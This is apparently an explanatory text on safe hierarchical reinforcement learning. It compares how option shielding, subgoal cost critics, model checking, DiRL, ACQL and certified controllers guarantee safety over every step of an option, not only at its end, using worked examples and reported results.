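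A verdict of {clean, violated} is more useful if the monitor also records which option caused it. The set kept for the whole trace can reveal only the first unexplained gap, because after that it already contains "violated". The monitor should therefore also check each option separately, starting from {clean} each time, and list the options that end with {clean, violated}.

Suppose an episode consists of ten options of ten steps each, and the designer can show that eight of them avoid decorations. The agent then needs 20 readings to cover every step of the remaining two options, plus one at the end of each of the eight, which makes 28 instead of 100. If each reading takes the detector 50 milliseconds, the agent spends 1.4 seconds on detection instead of 5, and the monitor can still give a definite verdict for the whole episode.

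If the verdict also sets the reward, the designer has to choose a reward for "unknown". If it is the full reward of 1, the agent learns to take the direct route across the decoration, as it does with boundary-only labelling. If it is 0, a nine-step detour that has been proved safe is worth 0.430 and the direct route, with its labels unread, is worth 0, so the agent learns the detour. But if no option has been proved safe, every delivery gets a reward of 0 and the agent has no reason to deliver the coffee. In that case, the agent has to read every label during training, even if it reads fewer later.

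## The probability and proof of safety over a whole option

A monitor detects a broken decoration only after the agent has stepped on it. To prevent this, the planner needs a measure of an option's safety before starting it. The Logical Options Framework stores an expected safety cost for each option, but that cost depends on both the risk of a route and its length. A probability of safety separates risk from length, provided it covers every step of the option and not only the last.

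Suppose each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A boundary reading checks only the last step of an option, which is safe with probability 0.99. The probability that all the steps of a 50-step option are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. For three such options in a row, it is about 0.22. To raise the probability for one option to 0.99, the designer must cut the risk per step from 1% to about 0.02%.

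These results assume that violations at different steps are independent. If the agent breaks the rule at every step in 1% of runs and never in the others, the risk at each step is 1%, but the whole option is safe with probability 0.99. If no run contains more than one violation, the risks at the 50 steps add up to 0.5, so the option is safe with probability only 0.5. The risk at each step therefore doesn't determine the risk over the whole option, so a method has to follow whole runs to find it.

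### Probabilistic Option Shielding

A shield checks an agent's choices against safety rules and blocks or discourages the unsafe ones. In probabilistic logic shields, an earlier method, a logic program uses the sensor readings to compute the probability that each possible action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It usually looks only one step ahead.

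Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the method to options. If pₜ is the probability that the action at step t is safe, and the option o takes T steps from state s, they define

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ₋₁ ], with the last factor at step T − 1.

E averages over all the ways the option could run. On the five-step route over the decoration, the factors are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their product is 0 even though the last factor is 1.

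Multiplying the per-step safeties within each run before averaging over runs accounts for dependence between steps. Suppose a 50-step option takes a safe corridor on half of its runs and a risky one, with a safety of 0.98 per step, on the other half. The average safety per step is 0.99, and raising it to the 50th power gives 0.605 for the whole option. The correct figure is the average of 1 and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.68.

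The definition has a recursive form:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o)) ].

The first action a has to be safe. The option then stops in the next state s′ with probability β(s′). If it continues, the rest of it has to be safe too. On the five-step route, the option has a safety of 0 from every cell before the decoration and 1 from the decoration onwards.

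Calculating the average exactly would require the environment's transition probabilities, so the agent instead learns an estimate, called a critic, from experience. After each step, it computes the expression inside the brackets using its current estimate for s′, and moves its estimate for s towards the result. If the estimate for s is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step onto a decoration lowers it to 0.45. Over repeated runs, the low value spreads back to the cells where the option starts.

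Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if no option lasts longer than some fixed number of steps. They need this limit because if an option never ended and all its actions were safe, the equation would only require the probability to equal itself, so any number would be a solution. The solution also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among options, so the agent can train the critic in advance on data from any high-level policy.

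#### Choosing among options

The shield multiplies the high-level policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy chooses a direct route with probability 0.8 and a detour with probability 0.2, and the routes have safeties of 0.10 and 0.95. The products are 0.08 and 0.19, so the shielded agent takes the direct route about 30% of the time instead of 80%. Its chance of a violation falls from 73% to about 30%.

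The shield discourages the dangerous option without forbidding it. If training raised the policy's preference for the direct route to 0.99, the shielded agent would still take it about 91% of the time. The shield also compares options only with each other, so when every available option has a safety of 0.01, rescaling restores the original probabilities. A designer who needs a minimum level of safety would have to add a threshold and a safe fallback.

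The estimate also stops at the end of the option. An option can finish safely in a situation from which every next option is dangerous, as with the simulated robot that arrived at its turning point too fast to stop. The logic program evaluates single steps, so enforcing a rule such as "after stepping in water, never enter the electrical room" requires adding the automaton's state to the critic's input.

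#### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested their method on two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a fixed goal, which earned a reward of 1. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. A violation ended the episode. The Large Map (43 by 43 cells) also had a military zone that was always forbidden. On the smaller Stochastic Map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of the one it had chosen, so braking next to a pedestrian could fail.

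The agent had four ready-made options, one for each direction, that took it to the next intersection. Every method used PPO and trained for 500,000 steps with 10 random seeds. The baselines chose either single actions or options. Some had no protection, and the others used a one-step shield, a fixed penalty for violations, or a cost limit with an adjustable penalty, as in PPO-LTL. The table gives the reported reductions in violations.

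| Map | Baseline | Pretrained critic | Critic learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | options, no protection | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | options, cost limit | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | options, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | options, cost limit | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | single actions, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

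On the Large Map, the other three baselines also had few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal. On the Stochastic Map, all the methods learned an almost optimal route, and the option shield had fewer violations than every baseline.

The most informative comparison is with the one-step shield on the Stochastic Map, because both methods used the same rules and solved the task. But it doesn't isolate the value of looking further ahead, since one agent chose single actions and the other chose options.

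The online critic is the fairer test of safe learning, because a pretrained critic needs data and Ascari and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred while collecting it. The online critic still allows some violations. In tuning runs with three seeds, the chosen cost-limit baseline had 773 violations on the Large Map, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130.

#### What the estimate assumes

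The researchers assume that the safety rules are correct, the sensors have no noise, the options are given, and every option ends within a bounded time. They also assume that the safety of each step is independent of the safety of the others, given the run's states and actions.

That last assumption matters when sensors are uncertain. Suppose a dark patch along a corridor has a 20% chance of being a spill, and the agent walks on it for five steps. Multiplying the safety probabilities of the steps gives 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, but all five steps are on the same patch, so the probability that the whole walk is safe is 0.8. The experiments don't test this because, with correct rules and perfect sensors, each action in LogiCity is either safe or unsafe, and every factor in the product is 1 or 0.

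### Costs between subgoals

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) counts costs instead of estimating a probability. In ITES, the paper's method, a high-level policy picks a new subgoal every k steps and a low-level policy moves the agent towards it, so each interval resembles an option of fixed length. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state and must keep its average total cost per episode below a limit.

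A neural network called the cost model first checks whether the subgoal itself is safe. The researchers found that this boundary check wasn't enough, because the high-level policy could learn to pick safe subgoals that the low-level policy couldn't reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They therefore added a high-level cost critic, which learns from all the costs the agent collects during each interval. If the agent crosses a danger zone between two safe subgoals, the critic counts every step of the crossing. It also estimates costs up to the end of the episode, so it can learn that a safe interval leads to a dangerous one.

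The low-level policy has its own check. During training, a learned model of the environment predicts where the policy will take the agent, and the cost model estimates the cost of one predicted state, chosen at random from the steps before the next subgoal. Gorbov and colleagues tried adding up the costs of all the predicted states, but training became less stable and the results less safe.

Over many samples, the random check measures the average safety of a movement's steps, not the probability that the whole movement is safe. If eight of nine imagined steps are certainly safe and the other is certainly a collision, the average is 8/9, or about 0.89, but the chance of a safe trip is zero. If each step instead had an independent 0.89 chance of being safe, the average would be the same, but about 35% of trips would be safe. Training on the average still pushes the policy away from both kinds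 of movement.

When Gorbov and colleagues removed the low-level check in an ablation, costs varied more between runs, which they attribute to violations on the way to safe subgoals. This version kept the other high-level safety terms, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the agent counted costs only at subgoals.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Cost limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
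| Four-legged robot, C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 25 | 500 |
| Four-legged robot, W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 200 | 500 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 25 | 100 |

These results are averages over five seeds. Agents with a single policy rarely solved the tasks, and some kept their costs low by standing still. ITES met the limit on average in all three tasks, but such a limit is far weaker than "always not p". In the W-shaped maze, agents spent on average more than a third of the episode too close to a wall.

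### What a proof over options covers

A designer who wants to prove that no sequence of options can break a rule can use a model checker, a program that explores every path through a finite model. The argument in this section applies standard reasoning about simplified models to options and doesn't come from a paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning.

Suppose the model has one transition for each option and each place where it can end, and each transition is labelled with its end state's label. In the office, the option from the coffee machine to the office has the label {o}. The model checker finds no path that contains d and reports a proof of "always not d". The proof is valid for the model and for every boundary trace, but the real agent may step on the decoration while executing the option. Checking more paths through the same model would not reveal the error.

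To cover the whole movement, each transition needs every proposition that might hold on the way. For an option o that starts in x and ends in y, let

May(x, o, y) = the union of all labels at all steps of all possible runs of o from x to y.

If the real agent ever meets d, it does so during some option, so the label of that option's transition contains d. The model then has a path that contains d. So if no path in the model contains d, no real run can contain it either.

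However, the model checker may reject a safe plan. Suppose the model treats a room of 20 cells as a single starting place, and the option crosses a decoration from only one of those cells. The label then contains d for the whole room, even if the previous option never leaves the agent in that cell. Splitting the room into two starting places removes the false alarm but makes the model larger. If the agent could slip onto the decoration even once in a million runs, splitting won't help, because the violation is possible. The designer then needs a bound on its probability.

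These labels are unsound for "eventually p". If an option passes the coffee machine on only some of its runs, its label still contains c, and model checking would wrongly show that the agent always gets coffee. A proof of "eventually" needs labels containing only the propositions that occur on *every* run. Requirements that depend on order need more than such labels, so the designer can give each transition the set of automaton states in which its runs could end, as a monitor does after a gap in the trace.

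As with gaps in a trace, the label has to cover every possible run, so one built from test runs doesn't support a proof.

### Safe paths on the edges of a task graph

A planner can also work with end states alone if each option counts as successful only when its whole path was safe. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in an algorithm called DiRL. The designer writes a task in a small language with phrases such as "achieve b" and "ensuring b". Software turns the task into a graph whose vertices are regions of the environment and whose edges are subtasks.

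Each edge e has a set of safe trajectories. For "ensuring the agent avoids the obstacle", the set contains only trajectories whose states all lie outside the obstacle. A run achieves the edge if it reaches the next region and its trajectory up to that point is in the set. An agent that enters the obstacle before reaching the next region therefore fails the edge, even though it starts and ends correctly.

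DiRL trains a policy for an edge, estimates its probability of success P(e) from sample runs, and gives the edge a weight of −log P(e). Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then searches for the path through the graph with the lowest total weight. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 have a total weight of 0.33 and a joint success rate of 0.72, so DiRL selects them over a single edge with a success rate of 0.7.

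The order of training matters because an option's safety depends on where the previous one left the agent. DiRL trains each edge from the states where the earlier policies end. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the finished plan satisfies the task with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the total cost of the route. The bound holds for the true edge probabilities, but the algorithm only estimates them.

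In a simulated building with 16 rooms, the researchers tested five tasks of increasing length, with 10 runs each. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The baselines, including HRM, coped with at most the two shortest tasks. Like DiRL, HRM reads a label at every step, so the difference reflects planning and training rather than missed events. DiRL also did well with a simulated robot arm, but those tasks only had things to achieve, with no "ensuring" condition.

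Success rates don't separate timeouts from collisions, a difference that matters for safety. An edge on which the agent runs out of time in 10% of runs has the same cost as one on which it hits the obstacle in 10% of runs. A designer who cares more about avoiding collisions than delays would have to estimate the two probabilities separately.

Later methods kept the path condition. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the same kind of graph, with safe trajectories for each edge. In *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024), one edge has the condition ¬d ∧ a, and the method treats each edge as the task of reaching one thing while avoiding another. If the agent checked ¬d ∧ a only on arrival, it could cross d on the way, just as the coffee agent crosses a decoration before reaching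 a clean office cell.

### A safety condition for each automaton state

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) attaches the condition to the states of the task automaton instead. ACQL finds the transitions after which the task can no longer succeed and requires the agent to avoid the labels that trigger them. For the task "avoid the obstacle until you reach the first goal, then go to the second", it forbids the obstacle in the automaton's first state and allows it afterwards.

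A safety score is positive when the current condition holds and negative when it doesn't. ACQL learns to predict the lowest score the agent will receive from now on. If the future scores are 0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the sum and the last score are both positive, but the lowest score, −0.2, shows the violation. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted lowest score is above zero.

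Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with the Logical Options Framework and with CRM plus reward shaping. They used three simulated robots, five seeds and 16 test episodes per seed. The table gives success rates for the tasks with an obstacle.

| Task | Robot | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid the obstacle | point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
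| | quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| | four-legged | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid the obstacle until the first goal, then reach the second | point mass | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| | quadcopter | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | four-legged | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Circle between two goals, always avoid the obstacle | point mass | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | quadcopter | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | four-legged | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

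The figure of 60% has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is what three perfect seeds and two complete failures would produce. On the two tasks without an obstacle, the Logical Options Framework succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes, so its options could reach the goals. Its penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step did not teach them to avoid the obstacle reliably. Replacing ACQL's lowest score with a sum of costs reduced its average success on the obstacle tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulated cabinet, where it succeeded in all 16 test runs, and then used it on a real arm.

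ACQL chooses again after every action, so it is not an option method, but each action in the simulated comparison lasted four or five simulator steps. The printed algorithm reads one safety score per action. Unless the simulator's code also checks the steps in between, each action is a short option labelled only at its boundaries, and the reported success rates could include runs that briefly entered the obstacle.

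#### Why a positive score is not a guarantee

The method constrains the *expected* lowest score, which allows some violations. If the lowest score is 0.5 in 90% of runs and −1 in the other 10%, the expected value is 0.35 and the action passes.

The learning rule can make the estimate even more optimistic. It takes the smaller of the current score and the average prediction for the next state, when it should find the lowest score in each run and then average those. Suppose the current score is 0.1, the next is 1, and the one after that is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The prediction for the next state is 0.8, so the rule returns 0.1. The true expected lowest score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1, or −0.01, so the action should fail the test. In a deterministic environment, the two calculations give the same result.

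Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to the best safe policy in a finite environment if a discount factor for safety rises to 1. In their experiments, they stopped raising the factor at 0.98 to keep learning accurate. By their update rule, if the safety score is 1 for n actions and −1 from then on, the prediction is 1 − 2 × 0.98ⁿ. This is positive when n is 35 or more, so an action can pass the safety test even if a violation is certain to follow 35 actions later. ACQL can usually still avoid the violation because it repeats the test at every action. A planner that used the same estimate to approve uninterruptible 50-step options could approve one that is certain to cause a violation.

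### Learned estimates and verified bounds

The critics in these methods are estimates, and training does not bound their error in a particular state. Test runs can bound the average risk. If an option completes n independent runs without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that its average risk is below the value in the table.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the risk per run |
|---|---|
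| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If each edge succeeded in 100 of 100 runs, DiRL's plain estimate would be a success rate of 1 for each edge, and its formula would also give 1 for a three-edge plan. The limit from the table instead gives a success rate of at least 0.97 for each edge and at least 0.91 for the plan. Confidence in the plan's figure is somewhat lower because all three edge limits have to hold. These figures apply only to the tested policy, in the same environment and with the same distribution of starting states.

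*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) builds statistical guarantees of this kind into a planner. The method divides the environment into rooms and trains a policy for each exit of each room. A policy succeeds only if it reaches the exit and every state on the way is safe. Along with each policy, the algorithm learns a small model of the room. A bound, which holds with a chosen level of confidence, limits how far the model's success rate can be from the real one. The planner then needs only the success rates, because they already account for the safety of the path. In a gridworld with moving obstacles, the combined controller reached a distant target with high probability, close to the rate the models had predicted, while an ordinary deep learning agent could not reach it.

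Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, go further and verify a bound mathematically. Their method, CLAPS, uses the same kind of graph as DiRL but learns a certificate for each edge along with the policy. The certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, much like the barrier function in Cao and colleagues' monitor. It has to meet four conditions:

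- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every state where the edge can start.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Until the agent reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step.

If a quantity starts at 1 or below, never becomes negative and falls on average, its chance of ever reaching λ is at most 1/λ. If λ is 100, the agent enters the unsafe region before the target in at most 1% of runs. Because the average keeps falling, the agent also eventually reaches one or the other. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which helps when a plan has many edges.

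The bound covers the whole edge, however many steps it takes, and doesn't require the steps to be independent. It also holds from every starting state, not just on average over the usual ones. With λ at 100, the risk is at most 1% per edge, and three edges in a row therefore succeed with probability at least 0.97. The three 50-step options had a probability of only 0.22 because their 1% risk applied to each step.

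A learned function that seems to meet the four conditions is still an estimate. The guarantee comes from checking the conditions over the whole state space, which requires a bounded state space, a known continuous equation for how the system moves, and a known distribution for its random disturbances. A ready-made option in an unfamiliar building meets none of these requirements without further work. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances.

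Their model also uses discrete time steps, so the certificate doesn't cover the motion between them. If a robot could cross a thin obstacle within one step, the designer would have to enlarge the unsafe region by the distance margin, vD/2, before training the policy and its certificate.
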